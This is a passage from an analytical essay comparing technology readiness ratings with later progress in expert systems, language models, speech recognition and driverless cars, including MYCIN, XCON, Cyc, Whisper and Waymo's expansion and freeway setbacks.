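| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 |

MYCIN received 52 favourable ratings and the best specialist received 50, a difference that means little with only ten cases. Still, with a few hundred rules, MYCIN had matched specialists at a task that doctors found hard. It depended, though, on a physician to examine each patient first and on someone to write up the relevant facts.

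According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the same book, the team meant to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and retired the infectious disease rules in 1978. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give MYCIN as an example of TRL 7, which seems high for a program that never reached the wards. The TRL 9 rating for narrow systems doesn't depend on MYCIN, though, since other expert systems became products.

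XCON, originally called R1, configured computer orders for Digital Equipment Corporation. Customers could choose individual parts, so nearly every order was different, and staff had to check that the parts would work together and add any that were missing. Digital had tried and failed to automate this with ordinary software. *The Formative Years*, a 1981 account by the program's developer, McDermott, describes a test on the 50 most recent orders. Six experts found 12 mistakes in the program's output, all easy to fix, and ten of them concerned details finer than staff normally worked out. Digital put the program into regular use in January 1980. According to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a page of university lecture notes, by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving the company an estimated $25 million a year.

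### Why growth stalled

People had to enter all the knowledge in these systems. McDermott would run some orders, show the results to an expert, talk through each mistake and write new rules. The first version of his system handled simple orders with about 250 rules. Five months later it had about 750, because handling special situations took twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

McDermott almost started with Digital's older PDP-11 computers. Configuring them was the same task in the abstract, but they had more than ten times as many components, and the constraints were more ambiguous. McDermott thought that if the project had begun there, Digital would probably never have adopted the program. So even a modest increase in breadth, within the same kind of problem, might have been too much for a first product.

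The MYCIN team removed the medical rules and used the empty shell, EMYCIN, to build expert systems in other areas of medicine and in engineering. The inference engine was therefore not the bottleneck, but each system needed its own rules. *Major Lessons from This Work* concluded that the method suits problems with a bounded vocabulary and a fixed list of possible answers. MYCIN's list had 120 organisms, but nobody could draw up such a list for everyday life.

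McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called such programs brittle because they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually failed to detect their own limits. Given a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then. MYCIN did not represent illness or death, and did not really represent patients either. A doctor would notice the problem and treat the diarrhoea, so the program was safe only if its user supplied the common sense it lacked.

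The rules also went out of date. Polit, a Digital employee, writes in *R1 And Beyond* that upkeep is probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital's engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon University, before they could maintain XCON themselves. By then it had about 1,000 rules, and it later grew to 2,500. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) cites Digital's estimate that 40–50% of the system's product knowledge changed every year. If those changes were spread evenly over 2,500 rules, engineers would have had to rewrite four or five rules every working day.

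In the 1980s, Japanese, European and American funding agencies invested heavily in expert systems. In *From So Simple a Beginning*, Shadbolt (2022) blames the later disenchantment on inflated expectations and the difficulty of maintaining large systems. XCON was worth maintaining because Digital configured thousands of expensive machines a year, but few other tasks were repeated so often with so much money at stake.

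### Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984, at a research consortium in Texas, to write down the common sense that expert systems lacked. Its staff used a formal language based on logic to enter facts too obvious for an encyclopedia, such as that people cannot be in two places at once. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually contain enough of this knowledge to read ordinary text and learn the rest on its own.

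The work proved enormous, partly because everyday statements are true only in context. Vampires exist in *Dracula*, for example, but not outside fiction. Cyc's staff therefore divided the knowledge into thousands of "microtheories", each of which only has to be internally consistent. Over almost four decades, they spent more than a thousand person-years on the project and accumulated tens of millions of statements.

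Cyc found customers, but mostly for specialised uses, such as helping medical researchers search patient records. It never achieved the self-sustaining learning that Lenat had hoped for. In 2023, the year he died, Lenat and Gary Marcus published *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, which proposed combining systems like Cyc with language models, whose knowledge was by then broader.

### From TRL 1 to everyday use

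Martínez-Plumed and colleagues divided expert systems into three levels and gave them the same ratings in both editions.

| Level | What the system has to handle | TRL | Reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, fixed knowledge | Rules that experts have entered for one specialism | 9 | Many companies still run such rules, often inside database software |
| Narrow, changing knowledge | Uncertainty, and knowledge that the system revises for itself | 5–9 | Products exist, but many still need people to do much of the maintenance |
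| Broad knowledge | Common sense, creative responses and awareness of what it does not know | 1 | Nobody had shown true common sense, even in research |

XCON shows the difference between the first two levels. Its knowledge changed constantly, but people did the changing.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues repeated in 2022 that the third level needed fundamental research, and pointed to the lack of recent progress. They knew that language programs had begun to do well on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense in which a program must work out what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, "it" means the trophy. But they cited critics who doubted that higher scores on such tests meant real progress.

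The same edition covered language models, the technology that would make the step to broad knowledge, in a different chapter and on a separate chart. It gave them high ratings for language tasks, TRL 3–5 for more complex tasks that involve images and other inputs, and TRL 1–3 for reasoning and common sense. It also described how GPT-3 could answer questions, write essays and translate.

A language model can learn that cholera patients need fluids by predicting words, without anyone writing that rule. Text about cholera mentions fluids so often that picking up the connection improves the model's predictions. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues credit much of the recent success to the transformer's attention mechanism, which lets a model look for related words by their content, wherever they occur in the passage. Because one training run covers medicine, law and cookery, adding a subject no longer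 requires a new team of experts and programmers.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In November 2023, the company reported that 100 million people used it every week. By then, AI systems with broad knowledge had reached the level of real operation on the Commission's scale.

### Breadth, and knowing what one does not know

Breadth has advanced furthest of the abilities in the top level. Humanity's Last Exam consists of difficult questions that specialists wrote in more than a hundred subjects. In January 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al.) reported that the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%. Fable could use tools, so part of the difference may come from looking things up or running calculations. That hardly matters to a customer, but it means the score measures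 a whole system, not just what the model remembers.

Awareness of limits is patchier. AA-Omniscience, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, includes questions of fact that a model can decline to answer. The firm calculates how often a model guesses when it doesn't get the right answer. If *W* is the number of wrong answers and *D* the number of questions the model declines, the guess rate is

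*g* = *W* / (*W* + *D*).

The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the other three come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The last column shows what each rate would mean for a user if every model answered 60% of the questions correctly, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Model | Guess rate | Share of its answers that would be right |
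|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% | 72% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% | 75% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% | 93% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 97% |

A low guess rate shows self-knowledge only if accuracy is also good, because a model that declined every question would score zero. Still, guess rates varied widely between models. Astra was among the strongest models available, yet it guessed on more than half of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, so greater knowledge does not automatically bring awareness of its limits. The Gemini figures suggest that developers can reduce guessing with existing methods if they prioritize it. Long tasks may be harder, given Rabanser and colleagues' mixed results on agents' confidence.

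MYCIN handled unfamiliar input better than a language model sometimes does. When given the name of a bacterium that wasn't in its vocabulary, it replied "unrecognized response". A language model isn't limited to a fixed vocabulary, so it can attempt the cholera question and will probably get it right, but it can also produce a fluent answer about a drug that doesn't exist.

### Whether the step was a research gap

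The new method is the clearest of the three signs of a research gap. The first systems to offer broad knowledge to the public learned it from text instead of hand-written rules. The Never-Ending Language Learner, a Carnegie Mellon program that began reading the web in 2010, is probably the closest thing to a trial of the old approach on the new data. It collected about 120 million statements in a form that a reasoning program could use. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues cited it as a laboratory prototype but saw nothing like common sense at that level. It is an imperfect control because it relied on machine learning itself and had far less computing power than today's models.

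The evidence on money and effort supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. Cyc kept growing and did not become a general reasoner. But nobody tested it against a fixed standard for forty years, so we know how many statements it contained but not how its performance changed over time.

Intermediate products were rare, although companies tried hard to build them. IBM's Watson came closest. In 2011, it beat the best human players of *Jeopardy!*, a television quiz that covers almost any subject. Shadbolt reports that IBM's attempt to repeat this success in medicine produced assistants for routine tasks, not a substitute for an accomplished physician.

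Watson's quiz win also suggests that the size of the step was partly a level artefact. Watson surely had broad knowledge above TRL 1, so the top level's other demands must have kept the rating down. If each demand had been rated separately, the chart would probably have fallen less abruptly, though common sense would still have been at the bottom. Reliability, cost and rules explain much less of the step. High maintenance costs kept narrow systems from spreading, but they can't explain why nobody had convincingly demonstrated common sense in a laboratory.

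So the step was real, if somewhat exaggerated. Whether anyone has crossed it with an expert system depends on what the term means. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues describe expert systems both by their purpose, extending human expertise, and by their method, chains of rules. Language models are successors to MYCIN in purpose but use a different method, and rule-based common sense has made little progress.

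In practice, the authors favour defining a technology by its purpose, since they counted Watson as an expert system "in a limited sense" even though it combined many techniques. This definition is also more useful to anyone who wants to know when a product will arrive. If a technology were defined by its method, a new method could never close its research gap and would only start another chart. However, a company that sold tools for writing rules would have been wrong to take ChatGPT as good news.

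Even when compared by purpose, language models don't include everything at the lower levels, so the levels aren't strictly nested. The first level requires certified knowledge and an explanation of the reasoning. Shadbolt points out that anyone can read a rule-based system's line of reasoning and contest it. A language model can write a plausible explanation, but its answer comes from billions of numbers that nobody can check one by one. Developers can recover some control by narrowing the system again. For instance, Nolla's acne prescriber in Utah has to choose from preapproved treatments, much as MYCIN chose from a fixed list.

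### Why a real gap did not mean a long wait

The wait for broad knowledge was short only when counted from the TRL 1 rating. McCarthy had called for programs with common sense in 1958, and Cyc was 38 years old when ChatGPT came out. A TRL of 1 describes how far a technology has developed but doesn't predict how long it will stay at that level.

The missing method was also older than it appeared on the chart. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues note that neural networks and the kind of training behind language models had existed for decades. The transformer dates from 2017, and OpenAI published GPT-3 in the spring of 2020, months before the first edition. By then, researchers had to make a known method larger and train it to follow instructions to reach the level. They were already doing this under another name, so someone who watched only expert systems would have seen no progress.

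Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that older things can be expected to last longer, shows how much the choice of starting date matters. In 2022, counting from the start of Cyc would have given the gap less than a 3% chance of closing within a year. Counting from the transformer would have given about 17%. Neither figure is a serious forecast, but the sixfold difference comes from using the age of the most promising method instead of the age of the problem.

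Once a model was good enough, there were few obstacles to releasing it to the public. It ran on OpenAI's computers, people could use it through a web browser, and no regulator had to approve it for general conversation. Users could also start with tasks where a mistake would do little harm, and they could check the answers themselves, as doctors using MYCIN would have had to do.

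## Speech recognition from spoken digits to open conversation

Few successful expert systems fell between narrow specialism and broad knowledge. Speech recognition has had successful products at nearly every stage, though it started with a very narrow task. In 1952, engineers at Bell Labs built Audrey, which recognised the ten spoken digits. It reduced each digit to a few measurements of its sound and picked the stored pattern that matched best.

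*Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* (Spicer, 2021), a history from the Computer History Museum, reports that Audrey was 90% accurate, and only when its inventor was speaking. Soniox's *A brief history of speech recognition* reports 97–99% accuracy for a single speaker who paused between words, and adds that engineers had to adjust the machine for each new voice. The gap between these figures widens over several digits. If errors are independent, a machine with 90% accuracy gets all of a seven-digit phone number right about 48% of the time, and one with 98% accuracy about 87% of the time.

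### Widening the task

A recogniser can become more general by handling more words, speech without pauses, unfamiliar voices, background noise, accents or other languages. Spicer points out that the early research projects often improved on only one or two of these at a time.

| System | Vocabulary | Speech without pauses | Whose voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audrey, 1952 | 10 digits | No | One speaker |
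| Harpy (Carnegie Mellon), 1976 | 1,000 words | Yes | Known speakers |
| Tangora (IBM), mid-1980s | 20,000 words | No | Known speakers |
| Sphinx (Carnegie Mellon), 1987 | About 1,000 words | Yes | Anyone |
| Dragon NaturallySpeaking, 1997 | Practically unlimited | Yes | Its owner, after training |
| Phone assistants, 2010s | Practically unlimited | Yes | Anyone |

These systems don't form a nested scale. Tangora knew far more words than Sphinx, but Sphinx could follow a stranger who spoke without pausing.

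Only the last two rows are products, but other speech recognition products went on sale earlier. In 1984 the Apricot became the first personal computer with speech recognition, licensed from Dragon Systems, and later that decade a talking doll called Julie responded to a few set phrases. Telephone menus worked for any caller but were built to recognise only certain answers. By the late 1990s, people who dictated to a computer could no longer tell which rare words were in its dictionary.

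### Where new methods mattered

In 1971 a study group under the computer scientist Allen Newell recommended that speech recognisers draw on six levels of knowledge, from raw sound up to meaning. According to *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, a review co-written by the speech researcher Raj Reddy, people thought the higher levels might require significant breakthroughs in AI. A simpler statistical method worked instead. James and Janet Baker used it in their Dragon system at Carnegie Mellon in the mid-1970s.

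The method, a hidden Markov model, treats speech as a series of hidden states, such as parts of sounds, each of which produces certain measurements with certain probabilities. Given a recording *X*, the program searches for the sequence of words *W* that maximises

P(*X* | *W*) × P(*W*).

The first factor is the probability that those words would produce that sound, and the second is the probability that anyone would say them. For example, "two" and "too" sound the same, but "two tickets" is much more likely than "too tickets". Linguists objected that no natural language works like this, but the program only needed an approximation of language good enough to choose between candidates.

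Data and computing power account for much of the progress in the more than twenty years between the Bakers' first system and NaturallySpeaking. Sphinx could recognize speech from new speakers because its developers trained it on recordings of many people. According to *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, NaturallySpeaking took 15 years to develop and succeeded without radically new algorithms. Its makers simplified existing ones until they ran in real time on an ordinary desktop computer.

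Deep neural networks brought the next important change, around 2010. At first they replaced only the part of the system that scored how well a sound matched a state, so researchers could keep the rest, and errors fell considerably. A few years later, the review still concluded that the basic algorithms had not changed substantially in 40 years, while the computing power available for training had grown a millionfold. Reddy and Baker, who co-wrote the review, had helped develop those algorithms and may have overstated how well they had lasted.

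OpenAI's Whisper, from 2022, used a single transformer network to turn audio into text, without a hidden Markov model. OpenAI trained it on hundreds of thousands of hours of audio from the web and whatever transcripts came with it, an approach called weak supervision because many of the transcripts are imperfect. The new idea was largely a way to get more data, since careful transcripts are expensive. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a continuing comparison of speech recognisers, found that 32% of the open models it listed in March 2026 derived from Whisper.

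### The Commission's four levels

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues divided speech recognition into four levels of generality and gave them the same ratings in 2020 and 2022.

| Level | What the system has to handle | TRL |
|---|---|---|
| Limited voice commands | Set instructions from a small vocabulary | 9 |
| Large vocabulary | Continuous speech in a restricted domain, as in dictation and phone assistants | 9 |
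| Free speech in restricted contexts | Any words, distant microphones, noise, accents and several speakers | 3–7 |
| Native-level free speech | Several languages in any conditions, as well as a native speaker would | 1–3 |

They expected more data and larger models to deal with noise and accents long before any system could handle prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech), emotion or the speaker's intention.

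The third level is ambiguous. Its name limits it to restricted contexts, but its definition requires a full transcript of any audio or video source, and its rating is justified partly by the difficulty of *unrestricted* contexts with many languages and accents. Two assessors could therefore disagree about whether the same product had reached the level.

### Human parity on the telephone

Researchers usually measure these systems by word error rate. They compare the system's transcript with a reference transcript and count the substituted words (*S*), deleted words (*D*) and inserted words (*I*). If the reference has *N* words,

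WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*.

If someone says "do not book the late train today" and the system writes "do book the eight train today please", the system has dropped "not", changed "late" to "eight" and added "please". Those three errors in seven spoken words give an error rate of 43%. The missing "not" reverses the meaning but counts no more than the extra "please". The rate can exceed 100% if a system adds enough words.

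Microsoft made the best-known claim of human-level performance in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo et al., 2016), which compared a system with human transcribers on two sets of recorded phone calls. In the Switchboard calls, strangers discuss an assigned topic, and in the CallHome calls, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. IBM repeated the comparison with its own system and different transcribers in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata et al., 2017).

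| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's human transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best human transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Microsoft's margin over human transcribers on Switchboard was 0.1 percentage points, or roughly 21 words in a test of about 21,400. The human error rate also depended on how carefully people worked. Microsoft added the recordings to a contractor's normal weekly workload, where one person transcribed and a second corrected. IBM's transcribers listened to each recording several times, and a senior colleague then checked their work. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) adds that people also made the reference transcripts, since a conversation has no other record of what was said.

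Saon and colleagues also explained why success on Switchboard did not carry over to CallHome. The training data included 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test, and the system was very good at memorising speech patterns. Only 15 of IBM's nearly 2,000 hours of training audio came from CallHome. The system therefore came close to human performance on familiar voices in a familiar style, but remained well behind on casual conversations between friends.

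### Noise, distance and conversation

By March 2026, the best system on the Open ASR Leaderboard had an average error rate of 5.42% on short English recordings, compared with 7.44% for Whisper large v3, from 2023. On longer recordings such as earnings calls, talks and interviews, the best average was 7.32%. But these tests are public, and Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) report signs in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* that developers have already tuned leading systems to the benchmarks.

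Speech recognition systems perform worse in tests that vary the conditions. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven widely used systems on read and conversational speech, then added echo, distance and other distortions. *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026) simulated how the same sentences would sound in furnished rooms with different amounts of noise. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) tested recognisers for financial voice assistants on four groups of British accents.

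| Test | Easiest condition | Harder conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Tay and colleagues, English | Reading aloud: 4.1% | Conversation: 19.9%; conversation with echo: 31.9% |
| Saini and colleagues, 15 leading open systems | Close to the microphone: 4.4% | Across a room with light noise: 10.1%; moderate noise: 20.5%; heavy noise: 41.3% |
| *Mind the Accent Gap* | Clean audio: 6.0% | Telephone: 12.9%; overlapping speech: 20.0%; combined conditions: 28.6% |

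Saini and colleagues kept the speakers and sentences the same, so the room and the noise must explain nearly all of the increase. In the heavy-noise condition, the voice was at most 6 decibels louder than the background and sometimes slightly quieter. People mishear in such conditions too, so a 41% error rate doesn't show how far the systems are from human performance. Tay and colleagues took read speech and conversational speech from different collections, so some of the gap between the two may come from the speakers or the recordings.

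More data of the right kind seems to help. In *Mind the Accent Gap*, models with extra training on telephone speech narrowed the gap on telephone audio. But Saini and colleagues note that developers already routinely train models on simulated echo, and the models still do much worse on speech recorded from across a room. Researchers have therefore not solved the problem of noise as fully as the Commission's report predicted, although they may yet do so without a new method.

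Systems can also invent words. Tay and colleagues inserted three to five bursts of noise, each less than half a second long, between stretches of speech. The average error rate on English conversation rose from 19.9% to 87.6%. On Korean conversation, where they counted characters instead of words, it reached 140.5%, which is possible only if systems added text that nobody had spoken. On English read aloud, the same bursts raised the error rate to only 6.7%. A person reading a transcript may notice an invented phrase, but a voice agent might act on it, for example by deleting everything when the user had only said "delete".

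Meetings combine several of these problems, because people sit far from the microphone, interrupt each other and expect the transcript to show who said what. According to *A Unified and Reproducible Experimentation Framework for Speech Understanding* (2026), pipelines of separate programs remain highly competitive with single models that do the whole job. Companies sell transcription for open recordings, so the third level now has products. Under the rule of plotting the best example anywhere within a level, these products would justify a 9, even though no system reliably handles everything in the level's definition.

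### Accents and languages

Accents alone may now be a smaller obstacle than noise, at least for careful speakers. Saini and colleagues recorded fifteen people, thirteen of them non-native speakers of English, yet the average error rate close to the microphone was only 4.4%. However, the speakers were reading aloud, and the researchers discarded 26% of the recordings, some for mispronunciations or hesitations.

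The size of the problem also depends on the accent and on what people are doing. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) found that every open model it tested did substantially worse on Nepali-accented English than on a standard test of audiobooks. In *PAREDA* (2026), a collection of research discussions, OpenAI's Whisper service made errors on about 18% of words from Australian speakers and 10% from Indian speakers. Playing the recordings at 1.5 times normal speed raised those figures to 26% and 15%, and widened the gap from about 8 percentage points to about 11.

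Spicer wrote in 2021 that speech recognisers handled only a handful of the world's thousands of languages. By March 2026, one of Meta's models covered 1,676. We know much less about how well it works in most of them, because the leaderboard tests only English and five other European languages. Small languages also have little transcribed speech, which is a problem because speech recognition has depended heavily on data.

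Adding languages can also reduce accuracy. When the chip company NVIDIA extended its Parakeet model from English to 25 languages, the average error rate in English rose from 6.05% to 6.32%, a small loss for most users. The best average for the five other European languages was lower than for English, at 2.67%, but those tests use read speech, while the English ones include meetings and financial calls.

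### Tone of voice

Speech-to-speech models take spoken input and reply in speech, some without first converting the input to text. Models that skip this step could respond to a tone of voice that a transcript leaves out. If a customer says "yes, go ahead" in a frightened voice, a good human assistant would check before doing anything.

Ayllon and colleagues at Hume AI, a voice AI company, tested this by having people rate how agents replied when a user's words and tone disagreed. Some agents still relied largely on the words, even with access to the audio. Hume has a commercial interest in expressive voices, but the finding fits the Commission's prediction that tone and intention would take longer. Only some of the agents had this problem, so existing methods may still bring progress.

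### Whether the scale makes progress look gradual

The number of levels affects the size of the drops in readiness. If the Commission's chart had included only the first and last levels, readiness would have fallen from TRL 9 to about 2 in one step. With the two levels between them, the largest drop between midpoints is 4. The arithmetic of refinement shows that extra labels alone could not have made the drops smaller. They were smaller also because engineers had built systems that worked at the intermediate levels, and people were buying those at the second level.

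Companies could sell flawed dictation programs because customers could make up for many of the weaknesses. Users paused between words, wore a headset, trained the software on their voice or corrected the text on the screen. A program that gets one word in twenty wrong is still valuable to someone who cannot type. As the programs improved, customers had less of this work to do, so a recogniser did not have to pass a single threshold to become useful.

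The narrow products also helped to produce the broader ones. Phone assistants sent their makers recordings, which companies used to train better recognisers. Robot vacuum cleaners provided much less useful data for teaching robots to handle objects, because a vacuum cleaner does not grasp objects.

Progress was less even than it appears from the series of products. Researchers moved to a harder test whenever they had nearly solved the last one, going from newspaper text read aloud to broadcast news and then to telephone conversations. After deep networks arrived, the best error rate on Switchboard fell from 14% to 5.8% in a few years, which may have been a jump. But a new method did not necessarily cause a sudden change in what people could buy. Hidden Markov models overcame a barrier that researchers had expected to require far more knowledge of language, yet customers could not buy a program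 that let them dictate at a normal pace until 1997.

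## Self-driving cars and the choice of scale

Dictation software could go on sale with many faults because its users corrected the text. Driving systems also reached customers early, with a person correcting them. The Commission's charts use the industry's standard scale for these systems as a scale of generality, but it mainly describes how much of the correcting the person still has to do.

### The six SAE levels

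SAE International, an engineering society, published the scale in 2014 and has revised it since. Its definitions rely on the operational design domain, the conditions a driving system is designed to handle. A domain can specify the type of road, speed, traffic, light and weather, and it can be limited to streets the company has already mapped.

| SAE level | What the system does | What the person does | Limited to a domain? |
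|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | All the driving | – |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | The rest of the driving | Yes |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises | Yes |
| 3 | All the driving | Takes over when the system asks | Yes |
| 4 | All the driving, and reaches a safe state by itself if it has to stop | Nothing | Yes |
| 5 | The same as level 4 | Nothing | No |

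Moving up this scale shifts responsibility from the driver to the system, but it doesn't necessarily increase the number of roads the system can handle. Tesla's driver-assistance software works on most American roads, but it is at level 2 because the driver has to supervise it. A slow shuttle that runs around a business park with nobody at the controls is at level 4. The levels are not nested, since the shuttle can't do everything the Tesla can.

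The levels are closer to nested if the domain stays the same. A car that can get through a traffic jam with nobody watching can also do it with somebody watching. Level 3 is still an exception, because the car has to hand control back to a person, which a robotaxi never needs to do. Under the United Nations rules for automated lane keeping, a car must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds after asking the driver to take over. In that time it covers about 170 metres at 60 km/h and 360 metres at 130 km/h.

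One feature can also change level during a journey. In the 2022 edition, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues describe a lane-keeping system that is at level 4 on a well-lit motorway, level 3 at night and level 2 in rain, fog or snow. A traffic-jam system might drop from level 4 to level 2 when traffic thins out. They say the levels simplify a problem with many dimensions and advise caution when interpreting any TRL assigned to a level.

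Only the last step, from level 4 to level 5, is purely about generality. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues note that the two levels differ only in the size of the domain, and they consider level 5 "somewhat ill-defined" because a domain without limits is hard to accept. Human drivers have limits too, so the researchers settle for the conditions that a typical driver can handle, including darkness, moderately bad weather and complicated junctions.

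### How the Commission rated the levels

In the first edition, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used the automation levels as their scale because people usually discuss self-driving cars in those terms. They noted that a scale could instead use the situations a fully automated car can manage, from simple trips to complex ones. Their text is inconsistent with the caption under the chart, and the ratings changed again in the 2022 text.

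| SAE level | TRL in the 2020 text | TRL in the 2020 caption | TRL in the 2022 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 5–7 | 5–9 |
| 4 | No figure | 5–7 | 4–7 |
| 5 | 1–3 | "Very low" | 2–4 |

The 2020 edition counted this chart among the flatter, more promising ones. But a person drives or supervises at the first three levels, and level 0 has no automation, so the ratings of 9 at those levels mostly show that cars are a mature product. Of the caption's three other ratings, two are in the middle of the range and one is near the bottom. The largest drop is between levels 4 and 5, where the levels start to measure breadth.

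The 2020 text also uses level 4 vehicles as evidence for its level 5 rating. It cites Waymo cars that drove around Arizona with nobody at the wheel and small delivery vehicles from the company Nuro. Both worked only in limited areas, which makes them level 4 by definition.

The 2022 edition moved these examples to level 4 but rated that level no higher than TRL 7, on the grounds that no country had a legal framework under which commercial systems were operating. It also praised Waymo's driverless taxis, which had been open to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix since late 2020. It gave level 3 a top rating of TRL 9 for Honda's traffic-jam system, which Japan had approved. If the chart plots the best team anywhere, level 4 should also have been rated 9 because of Waymo.

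### A scale of places, speeds and weather

To measure generality, we can hold responsibility fixed, with no driver in the car, and vary the conditions instead. Each row of this table includes everything in the rows above it. The ratings are rough estimates for December 2026.

| What a driverless car has to handle | Evidence | TRL |
|---|---|---|
| Suburban streets in one dry area | Waymo has served the public around Phoenix since 2020 | 9 |
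| Streets in many cities, by day and night and in ordinary rain | Waymo carries paying passengers in 15 US cities | 9 |
| Freeways in those cities as well | Waymo opened them to passengers in November 2025 but has now stopped using them | 7 |
| Snow and severe storms as well | Waymo has started in snowy cities, but storms can still halt its service | 5–7 |
| Anywhere a typical driver would go | No company offers this | 2–4 |

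The curve is hardly flatter on the new scale, where its largest drop between midpoints is 3, compared with 4 on the 2020 chart. But the new scale can show progress that the old one cannot. Waymo's service has been at SAE level 4 ever since the company removed the driver, so expanding from one group of suburbs to 15 cities would not change its position on the old scale.

The order of the rows is still a choice, and a company in Helsinki would probably have put snow before freeways.

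Freeways have a separate row because speed makes driving harder even where the road is simpler. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs nearly seven times as much at 65 miles per hour as at 25, and it has to recognise hazards from much farther away. A level 4 car must also be able to stop safely when it can't continue. It can pull over on a quiet street, but stopping in a freeway lane may cause a crash.

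### Waymo from Phoenix to fifteen cities

In 2018, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, received California's first permit for driverless testing. Automotive Fleet reported that the permit covered parts of five Silicon Valley towns. Waymo later expanded much faster.

| Date | Where Waymo offered driverless rides | Paid rides |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | Suburbs of Phoenix | Few, with a small fleet |
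| November 2025 | Five cities | Over 1 million a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County |
| February 2026 | Six metropolitan areas | Over 400,000 a week |
| November 2026 | 15 cities | Over 500,000 a week |

The November 2025 figures come from CBS News. The February 2026 figures and the count of 15 cities come from the Fortune article *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported openings in September in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, three of the newest cities.

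Waymo's rides have grown less steadily than the number of cities it serves. In its review of 2025, Waymo (2025) said it was on course for a million rides a week by the end of 2026. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting site, Waymo announced half a million rides a week in March and was still using that figure in November. September was a record month in California, but Hubbard (2026) calculates in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that weekly rides were only 8% above April's peak.

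The number of cities also makes the service look more widespread than it is. Herger (2026), in the German blog post *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg estimates that in September Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens each in Denver and San Antonio. California had about 357,000 rides a week, or roughly 70% of the total if the national figure was close to 500,000.

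Twelve of the service areas in that list add up to about 3,900 square kilometres, or one two-thousandth of the land in the contiguous United States. Waymo then added almost 250 square miles (about 650 square kilometres) in a week in late October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The share of American journeys that Waymo could make is much larger than its share of the land, because traffic is concentrated in cities.

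### Remote help, storms and roadworks

Waymo's cars have no driver, but remote staff can help them. In the third quarter of 2026, staff helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times, according to Hubbard's analysis of regulatory data. That is about 4 times per 100 rides, or once every 206 miles.

Passengers would notice only some of the 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, because almost half of the miles had no passenger aboard. If stops are as common with passengers as without them, help would be needed on about 2% of rides, given an average ride of 4.25 miles. Remote help is compatible with level 4 as long as the car can reach a safe state on its own and wait. But it adds to the cost, and the number of stops per mile did not fall from the second quarter to the third.

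Weather still limits Waymo's service. In 2020, Waymo ran its driverless tests only in dry areas. It now operates in rainy cities, but FutureSearch reports that storms in the Bay Area stopped the service on 23 November 2026 and that it restarted gradually two days later. There is less evidence on snow. Waymo opened in Denver only in September, so its public service there has not yet gone through a full winter. *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (Kast and Grainer, 2026) reports that Waymo began testing without a driver in that city in October.

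The clearest setback came on freeways. Waymo stopped using them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. It recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles and returned to freeways in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from every freeway in the state, and that the company paused freeway rides everywhere else.

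The freeway row gets a 7 instead of a 9 because of that history. A rule in one state would normally leave the best rating elsewhere unchanged, but here the company also withdrew the product from places where it was still legal. Waymo said the November incidents on US 101 caused no injuries or collisions. We can't tell how often its cars fail in construction zones because we don't know how many they passed correctly, but we do know that the first repair was not enough.

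### Tesla, China and the end of Cruise

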